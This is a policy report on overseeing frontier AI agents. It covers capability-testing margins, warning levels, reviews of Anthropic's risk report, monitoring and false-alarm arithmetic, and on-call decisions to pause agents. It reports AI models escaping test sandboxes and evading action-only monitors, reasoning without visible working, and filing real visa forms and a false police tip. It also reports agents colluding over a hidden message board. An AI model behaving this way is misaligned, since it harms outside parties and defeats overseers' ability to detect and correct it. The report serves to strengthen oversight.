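Scoring is simple when a program can check whether the agent copied a particular file. For open-ended work, people have to judge the result, and their judgement can disagree with the scores. Mythos 5 did very well on METR's software tasks, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR relied on judgement rather than a score to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion may well have been right.

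Evaluations also differ widely in how much independent measurement they involve. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and added a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR ran five tasks and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so someone at Anthropic still had to decide whether the findings met a threshold.

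### A safety margin for tests every three months

A model that is just below the threshold on the day of a test may be over it long before the next one. Developers therefore set a trigger line below the threshold. The distance between the two has to cover the growth that can occur until the next test, and also the time it takes to run that test, agree on the result and put the safeguards in place. If ability doubles every *d* months, the required margin is:

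*margin = 2^((interval + testing time + safeguard time) / d) × elicitation gap*

The elicitation gap is the ratio of what the model can do to what the testers got it to do. Suppose a developer's threshold is an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the fast doubling time of 3.6 months applies.

| Situation | Time to cover | Margin | Trigger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, instant results, safeguards ready | 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
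| Testing and review take 1 month | 4 months | 2.2 times | 19 hours |
| Safeguards take another 2 months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| The tests also bring out only half the real ability | 6 months | 6.3 times | 6 hours |
| The same, with tests every 6 months | 9 months | 11 times | 3.5 hours |

A developer worried about 40-hour attacks might have to act when its tests show a model carrying out six-hour ones. If the tests were accurate, the developer would be acting almost ten months before models became capable of 40-hour attacks. Product managers will understandably want to shorten that margin. Building the safeguards in advance is the best way to relieve this pressure, because it cuts two months from the margin without making anyone less safe.

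The example assumes smooth growth. A single jump between versions as large as the one that surprised Cotra would use up the margins in both of the first two rows. The company therefore has to test every substantially new model, including models it only uses internally, as well as testing on a schedule.

Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer. The buffer was measured by the scale of training rather than by ability, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic said all of these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the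 interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush elicitation.

Better elicitation helps, as the fourth row of the table shows, but at 2026 growth rates the longer interval roughly cancels the gain. Google DeepMind's framework sensibly allows the company to test more often or lower the alert line if progress suggests that the buffer has become too small.

### Warning levels based on behaviour

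A trigger can also depend on what AI systems have been seen to do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that could in theory signal loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring.

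They propose seven indicators. Scheming is covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate. Manipulation is exploiting vulnerable people or situations, and deception is systematically producing false beliefs. Self-preserving behaviour includes attempts to avoid shutdown or correction. Unauthorised resource acquisition occurs when, for example, an agent gives itself extra permissions. Goal misgeneralisation is skilfully pursuing an objective that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation, as when the hospital's agent cleared the backlog by marking scans as read. Drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour over successive rounds of use.

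The authors then define five warning levels above a normal state.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments |
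| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale with few ways to contain it |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments, academic research or real deployments, so the world had left level 0, and probably level 1, before they published. The summer's break-ins are harder to place. They began in test environments, which suggests level 1, but the models attacked real organisations, and measurable harm belongs to level 4. Two careful officials could therefore score the same break-in very differently.

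Before using the scale, an official would have to settle that question and decide what each level requires people to do, since the institute has left concrete mitigation strategies to later publications. Governments have the same gap, and researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, have noted the lack of agreed thresholds for an AI emergency. Unlike capability tests, the scale can register a behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only after the behaviour has happened.

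### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Capability tests measure what a model can do. When the concern is that a model might act outside its instructions, a developer also needs to know whether it is misaligned, which roughly means that it works towards things the developer would find unacceptable. Misalignment is much harder to test for, and the most instructive attempt so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

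In that report Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving traces. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and it argues that severe misalignment that shows up across many situations would probably have come to light already. It also argues that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage. It concludes that the risk is low, up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the level because of the cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

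Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

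The point about detecting a higher risk is the most damaging, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would give the verdict "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The verdict should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 7.6%. If the methods missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same verdict would lower it to about 1.2%.

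The reason people agree that the risk is low also matters for planning. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough harm, every new model weakens the reassurance, and someone has to make the argument again. Reassurance based on good safeguards would last somewhat longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

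### Where testing goes wrong

A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would in real use, or perform worse than it can. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that its models may notice tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

The company replies that awareness of tests only partly undermines its assessments. It also argues that a model could hardly carry out a large act of sabotage without reasoning about it at length, and would probably get caught at some point. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agrees that a model which consciously held back on research tasks would probably get caught over time. But the evidence that models are bad at hiding things comes from evaluations, which a model that was good at hiding things might have recognised. Mowshowitz adds that test awareness undermines assessments most in the case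 that matters, where the model is dangerously misaligned. More tests of the same kind can't fully answer that objection. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models and published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in 2025, called in May 2026 for evaluators to have deeper "white-box" access, so that they can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Tests can also miss a danger because nobody chose to measure it. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August report, despite the summer's break-ins. The argument for leaving them out is that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough. That may be correct for a report on catastrophes, but someone still has to set a trigger for the smaller, more likely event.

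A company that measures the right ability can still get different results from different measures. Mowshowitz calculates that Model 2, an unreleased system described in Anthropic's report, was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capability. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test bears much more directly on the research threshold, yet anyone following only the general index would have seen an unremarkable model. Mowshowitz suspects that the index score understates what Model 2 can do.

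Vague wording also gives a company more leeway. Anthropic's research threshold was originally defined as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI abilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified the first and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the two readings can differ greatly in practice. If researchers write code twice as fast but their experiments still wait for the same computers, their productivity has doubled without doubling progress. Anthropic chose the reading that takes longer to reach. It may well be the better definition, but the choice would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it before its models were anywhere near the threshold.

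In May Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat it was concerned about more closely. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. From such changes he predicts more generally that the company will find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below the line. On this view the frameworks show how a company thinks, but an outsider can't use them to predict what it will do on a given day.

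All of this matters more because the companies assess their own work. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, gained the power to request an outside review of the risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not use this power for the August report. METR evaluates models before release under an unpaid agreement, and it discloses that Anthropic can review and edit the published summaries. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research is unlikely to improve safety, but the redactions also prevent the public from checking the most important evidence.

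The companies have made some real improvements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers misalignment risks from agents that developers use internally. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), which reports this, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

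Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold also counts against the most cynical reading. But the company made the announcement in a share prospectus, and some investors may welcome accelerating research.

### Limiting the system instead of measuring it

Apollo Research proposes controls that do not depend on getting these measurements right. It considers governance based mainly on capabilities to be too immature to rely on, and recommends that organisations also control three things outside the model: the deployment context (where the system works and for what purpose), the system's affordances (the tools and resources it can reach), and its permissions (what it may do with them).

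The invented hospital could have gone through Apollo Research's steps in an afternoon. For the deployment context, it would ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems such as the pharmacy. For affordances, it would ask whether the agent needs each tool and list everything the tool makes possible. It would remove the command line, which the agent doesn't need for sorting unread scans. For permissions, it would let the agent order scans by urgency but not mark them as read. It would weigh the time saved by each further permission against the loss of human oversight. Apollo Research also wants organisations to plan for more advanced systems that might talk poorly informed staff into granting them more tools or permissions.

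The main attraction of this analysis is that the hospital can do it without knowing how capable the model is. A regulator could therefore ask for it now, without waiting for a science of evaluation. The federal guidance already includes the principle of least privilege, which covers much of what the analysis would require on permissions. Apollo also asks whether a system should be used in a particular setting at all, and accepts that some organisations should decide not to use it.

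The worse a failure could get, the stricter the limits should be. Apollo reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and sorted loss of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the economic damage threshold the US government uses to define a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The hospital's agent caused a deviation, so rules written for the worst degree would be far too restrictive there.

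This approach still depends partly on the model's abilities. Software has to enforce the permissions, and it only restrains an agent that can't find a way around it. The hospital never gave its agent the administrator's password, and the companies whose models escaped over the summer had not meant to let them attack real websites. So somebody has to test whether a given model can break the limits set for it. That question is narrower and easier to answer than whether the model can build a weapon or double the pace of research. The limits don't stop a thief who has stolen the weights from setting the permissions himself.

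Commercial pressure will also work against triggers. Apollo Research expects organisations to keep giving more capable systems wider access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Apollo names AI research itself as a high-stakes setting, and the pressure there is already strong. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for tasks including writing software and generating training data. A developer can limit the agents that do such work to a few tools and add more only when tests support it. This limits what the agents could do with an ability the testers missed, but it slows research every day, even if nothing would have gone wrong.

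## Watching systems during training, testing and use

Operators test an agent and set its permissions before it starts work. If the tests missed an ability, or a permission allows more than anyone realised, the operator can find out only by watching the agent run. The payroll company watched its agent by having an engineer read the logs at noon, which used up 14 of the 20 hours the company thought it had.

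The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI says their limits are poorly understood.

### What each kind of monitoring can see

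Suppose the payroll company had kept every record it could on the night its agent found the engineer's key. The network and access logs would show that someone tried to access the database with that key just after 10 p.m. Such logs are cheap to keep and work for any model, and an agent can't easily alter them if they are on a separate machine. But because the key is valid, the entry would look like an engineer working late.

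A record of the agent's actions covers the commands it ran, the files it opened and the tools it called. From this record, a reviewer could see that the agent read an old script and then used a key it found there, which is plainly not routine maintenance. But the record covers only what the logging software can track. If the agent starts a second program that keeps running on its own, the record may include only the command that started it. The record is also very long, and most of the commands from a night's work are uninteresting.

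Most frontier models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The agent might write that it lacks permission and that the engineer's key would solve the problem. A reviewer can then see why the agent plans to use the key before it touches the database. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers invest in reading this text alongside other safety methods, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the ability to monitor models this way might be fragile. The text may not contain everything that led to the action.

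Staff and customers notice things that no rule covers. An engineer, for example, may remember that the key's owner left the company in March. But people are slow, they notice only the effects that reach them, and few of them work at night.

Outsiders can tell what an agent did only from the traces it leaves on their own systems, and they often don't check for them. In July, Anthropic told three organisations that its models had entered their systems during tests. Two had not known about it, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

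No company could pay people to read all of these records. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a large language model as a monitor to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AI monitors are now the main form of oversight inside the companies, despite the federal warning against relying on them alone, and developers often build them from their own internal models (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*).

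### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million runs a day, ten of which involve serious misconduct. The monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even with this high accuracy, each day it misses one serious run and raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding anything wrong.

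If a person needs ten minutes for each of the 1,009 alerts, reviewing them takes 168 hours of work a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours clears 36 alerts in a shift, so the developer needs 28 reviewers on duty every day and about 40 on the payroll to cover weekends. Each reviewer will see a real case about once every three shifts, after dismissing more than a hundred false alerts, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

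| Monitoring | Serious runs caught, out of 10 | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The first monitor plus a second stage | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |

Catching more of the serious runs adds little to the reviewers' workload, because nearly all of it comes from harmless runs. The second stage in the last row is a slower, more careful check that passes on 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. People then receive about 28 alerts a day, and three reviewers on duty are enough to spend half an hour on each alert.

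The drawback is that the system now misses almost two serious runs a day instead of one, or about 700 a year. The change is probably still worthwhile, since 28 reviewers would get bored and miss some too. The developer should also have people check a random sample of the runs that the software dismissed. Otherwise the developer can't tell how many serious ones the software is missing.

The last row assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both are the same model with different instructions, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms, and the reviewers' queue will grow again. The second stage should do better if it looks at different evidence from the first, such as network logs instead of the agent's commands.

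OpenAI uses stages of this kind for its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a process that starts with activation probes, small programs that look for telltale patterns in the numbers inside a running model. The next stages are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI checks the process with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that in March the company's monitor was reviewing coding agents' sessions after they had ended, which can help an investigation but cannot interrupt an agent's actions.

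Serious incidents may also be far rarer than ten in a million. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those transcripts would have raised 481,000 false alerts, about 120,000 for every real incident. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so an investigator who knew to start with that partner's tests could have skipped most of the other transcripts.

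### Why developers watched their own runs less

AISI, which studies the dangers of AI, added real-time monitoring to its own tests only after an incident. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten controls on internet access, redesign the tests and monitor each one as it runs. By 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) had announced that most testing could resume.

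Companies had stronger reasons to watch their public products than the systems they used or tested internally. Customers complain, and some try to misuse the product, which attracts regulators and journalists if they succeed. Internal users are colleagues, and everyone believes that the test environment is sealed, so the team has little reason to watch its outgoing traffic. Anthropic's July incidents followed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left internet access switched on.

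Research runs are also harder to monitor. In a hacking test the agent has instructions to attack, so a monitor that looks for attacks will flag nearly every run, which makes the false-alarm problem much worse. Researchers may also change their set-up from week to week, and someone has to connect each new version to the monitoring.

The gap was tolerable as long as models could do little harm before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside each developer and check specific claims about its monitoring. These include claims that monitors cover every internal setting in which the company uses its models, and that the monitors can be trusted, which matters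 if they come from the same model family as the agents they monitor. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of such evaluations with OpenAI.

### How long Anthropic's October incidents went unnoticed

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed unintended actions by the company's models. The models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and on their own web tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

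*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. A department official said that nobody had compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

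In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to report having seen someone "matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached the detectives.

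| Action | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When it told the agency | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | Four to five months |
| 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | One to two months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days |

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) gives the dates for the tip and quotes the police department calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip, which had gone undetected for the first 72. A rule requiring notice on the day of detection would have cut the wait only to 72 days, whereas a monitor that caught the tip within a day would have cut it to ten, even if Anthropic had still taken nine days to call.

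The tip would have been hard to catch with simple rules. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to fill in and send a form. A monitor that only compared actions with instructions might have found no breach, and in a network log the tip would have looked like any other completed form. To catch it, a reviewer had to read the message and realise that the model had not seen anyone. The visa applications would have been easier to catch, because a run meant for a practice copy had connected to a live government site. A short list of permitted addresses could have blocked that connection and raised an alert.

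Anthropic responded by cutting live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic is right to put the monitoring first, but tests without the internet are less like real use.

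Smaller firms also test agents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents run by the company Trajectory Labs probed the site of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs was running an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so it had to expect that the agents might misbehave.

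The summer's break-ins were well known by then, but whatever supervision Trajectory Labs had did not keep its agents off a real website, and two more events followed the first. A test of this kind needs someone who watches the run as it happens and has the power to stop it. The model's developer can't be relied on for this, because its internal monitoring may not cover runs on another firm's computers.

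### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI has since tracked this in its tests of unreleased models. On 2 December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected, according to the accompanying technical report.

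According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

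AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This is a good reason to build stronger sandboxes even if the main worry is monitoring, because a harder escape gives the monitor more to detect.

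One possible cause of the decline is that models are getting better. A stronger model may be able to solve more of a problem without writing out the steps, so its text leaves more out. If so, developers may be unable to reverse the decline without making their models weaker.

A developer could easily miss the change in its own monitoring. Suppose the monitor in the worked example went from catching 90% of serious runs to 70%. It would raise 1,007 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and a manager who tracked the number of alerts would see nothing unusual. To detect the drop, the developer would have to plant known cases in the traffic regularly and count how many the monitor catches. Network logs and records of actions should stay useful for longer, since they don't depend on what a model writes about itself.

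### Agents with no central watcher

Outsiders have found some incidents before the companies disclosed them. Working for Transluce, a research organisation, Cable, Chiu and colleagues searched the public records of a web security service for *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026). They found agent activity going back to at least 6 March, two months or more before the incidents then known. A week after publishing that report, they reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) that agents had aggressively probed government sites, including two failed hacking attempts, but they found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

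Another group found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, argues that OpenAI had noticed the posts and told nobody. If so, the company detected them sooner than it appeared to, and its failure was not disclosing them.

An outside researcher can rarely prove whose agent left a trace, because only the operator has the records of the agent's actions and reasoning that would prove it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* names particular models in some cases, but lists the model and operator behind one set of newspaper searches as unknown.

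When someone downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own computer, the developer receives no logs or user reports. A privately run agent can be almost as hard to monitor, even if it uses a commercial model. The developer receives the requests that pass through its service, but it may not see what the customer's software does with the answers. The customer may not keep records of this, or may never check them.

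These systems are not far behind the ones that companies do watch. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, around the turn of the year anyone will be able to download a model about as skilled at hacking as those that broke out of their tests in the summer.

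Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find an experiment from June more worrying than the escapes. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang add that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

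Matias and Zhang wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, in response to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such thresholds can't account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has. This is close to Apollo Research's approach to permissions. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, so that developers aren't the only ones responsible for noticing and reporting incidents.

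Evidence about an AI incident may be split among the company that hosts a model, the firm that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent. The host has network traffic, the builder may have a record of the agent's actions, and the business knows what it asked the agent to do. No standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and Matias and Zhang want those written first because the evidence can't be combined without them. They also think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

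The proposal would work best for the many ordinary businesses that run agents carelessly. It would do much less about a criminal who runs an agent from downloaded weights on a private machine and does not intend to report anything. The owner of a system that agent attacks will probably be the first person to notice it.

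## Turning an alarm into a decision

Once someone notices that an agent is misbehaving, somebody has to decide what to do about it. At the payroll company this took five hours. The staff weren't careless, but while the agent kept working, they were settling questions the company could have settled months earlier: how serious such an event is, who may stop the agent, whom to wake, and what happens if nobody answers.

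### What to settle beforehand

The payroll company could have put its answers on one page.

| Level | What someone has seen | Who may pause the agent | Whom to wake | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tries once to do something its permissions block | The engineer on duty | Nobody; someone looks at it in the morning | The agent carries on |
| 2 | The agent uses a key nobody gave it, or keeps trying a blocked route | Anyone who sees it | The engineer on call and two deputies | Software pauses the agent after 15 minutes |
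| 3 | The agent reaches bank details or another company's system, or alters its own logs | Software does it at once | The head of security and an executive | The agent stays paused |

Each level depends on something a tired person can check. An engineer can look up in a minute whether the company ever gave the agent that key. Specialists may need weeks to work out whether the agent is misaligned, so a level that depended on their answer would be useless at night. The levels also don't require damage to have happened first. If level 2 required a financial loss, the alarm would stay at level 1 until the agent was already in the database.

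It makes sense to let many people pause the agent but very few restart it, because a mistaken restart can bring back the whole danger, while a mistaken pause loses a few hours of work. The federal guidance calls for senior executives to take part personally in both decisions. Taken literally, that would mean finding an executive before anyone could pause the agent. The company can respect the purpose of the guidance by letting anyone on duty pause the agent for a few hours and having an executive decide what happens after that.

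The list of people to wake should include deputies. Suppose each of the three people at level 2 sleeps through a call one night in five. If they do so independently, about one alert in 125 will wake none of them. Calling them one after another, with ten minutes for each to answer, could take half an hour, so the company should ring all three at once.

If a company doesn't choose a default response to an alarm, the agent carries on. Pausing is a better default for an agent that maintains servers, but it would be dangerous for one that adjusts drips in an intensive-care ward, where the default has to be that a nurse takes over.

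### When to stop under doubt

The person on call rarely knows whether an alarm is real. If the agent carries on, the expected loss is the probability of serious harm multiplied by the cost of that harm. If the person stops the agent, the company pays the cost of stopping whether or not the alarm was real. Stopping is therefore the better choice when:

*probability of serious harm > cost of stopping / cost of the harm*

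Suppose pausing the payroll company's agent for the night costs $2,000, because engineers have to finish the maintenance by hand, and the theft of everyone's bank details would cost $4 million. The threshold for pausing is then a 0.05% chance of theft, or one in 2,000. An engineer who sees the agent using somebody else's key might put the chance of theft at 5%. Letting the agent continue would have an expected cost of $200,000, a hundred times the cost of the pause, so the engineer should stop it even though theft is unlikely.

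If the 5% estimate is accurate, 19 out of 20 such pauses will prove unnecessary. Those 20 pauses cost $40,000 in total and prevent a $4 million theft. By this arithmetic, pausing would be worthwhile even if theft were much less likely, though a manager who looked only at the record of false alarms might conclude that the staff paused too often.

The engineer doesn't need precise figures. If the theft would cost only $400,000, the threshold rises to 0.5%, and a 5% chance is still ten times that. The decision depends more on the kind of stop, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the theft would cost $4 million and that nothing short of the listed action would prevent it.

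| Action | Cost | Worth doing if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent for the night | $2,000 | 0.05% |
| Pause all the company's agents for a day | $60,000 | 1.5% |
| Take the payroll system offline on payday | $1 million | 25% |

At 5%, the engineer should be willing to pause every agent but should leave the payroll system running. This is a good reason to build limited ways to stop things with little disruption. If the company's only off switch shuts down the whole payroll system, the engineer has to be five times as worried before using it.

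The rule needs adjusting when a stop would prevent only part of the harm. If the agent has already copied half the records, the pause can save at most about $2 million, so the threshold doubles to 0.1%. The rule also works badly for the largest harms. If the possible harm is human extinction, the formula justifies stopping almost anything permanently on almost any doubt. For dangers of that size, it is better to agree on evidence and thresholds in advance than to ask whoever is on call to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

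A harder problem is that the company pays for the pause while its customers' employees bear most of the harm from a theft. If the theft would cost the company only $400,000, the threshold that best serves the company is ten times as high as the one that would be best for everyone. A regulator could narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the damage, or by setting the threshold directly.

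### Why people on call hesitate

The engineer makes the same calculation, but with personal consequences. A needless pause annoys colleagues, and everybody knows who decided on it, while the blame for a theft is shared among a dozen people. If the engineer feels that the theft would be five times as bad personally as the needless pause, the engineer's threshold for pausing is 20%, which is 400 times the company's. At a 5% chance of theft, the engineer leaves the agent running.

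People also tend to wait because most earlier alerts were false and an innocent explanation is usually available, especially in a test that asks agents to attack things. The run may belong to another team that has spent days on it, and stopping it may destroy results that are hard to recreate. Asking for one more piece of evidence feels responsible, but the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Managers can make people more willing to pause a system by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for doing so in good faith, and by thanking the first person whose pause proves unnecessary. They can also count unnecessary pauses and start to worry if there are none. Finally, they can reverse the burden of proof, so that the person on call has to pause the agent unless there is good evidence that it is harmless. That person can then justify the pause by citing the rule, which helps when they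 have to decide in the middle of the night.

### The breach of Hugging Face, decision by decision

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of people receiving alarms about AI agents and letting the agents continue. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they turned an internal software library into a message board, where they shared discoveries and asked each other for help.

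The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column shows the number of days until 20 July, when OpenAI blocked the test everywhere.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they decided | What went wrong | Days to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No halt | Escalation: the leaders of incident response did not grasp what was happening | 55 |
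| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Decision: they had the warning and let the run go on | 23 |
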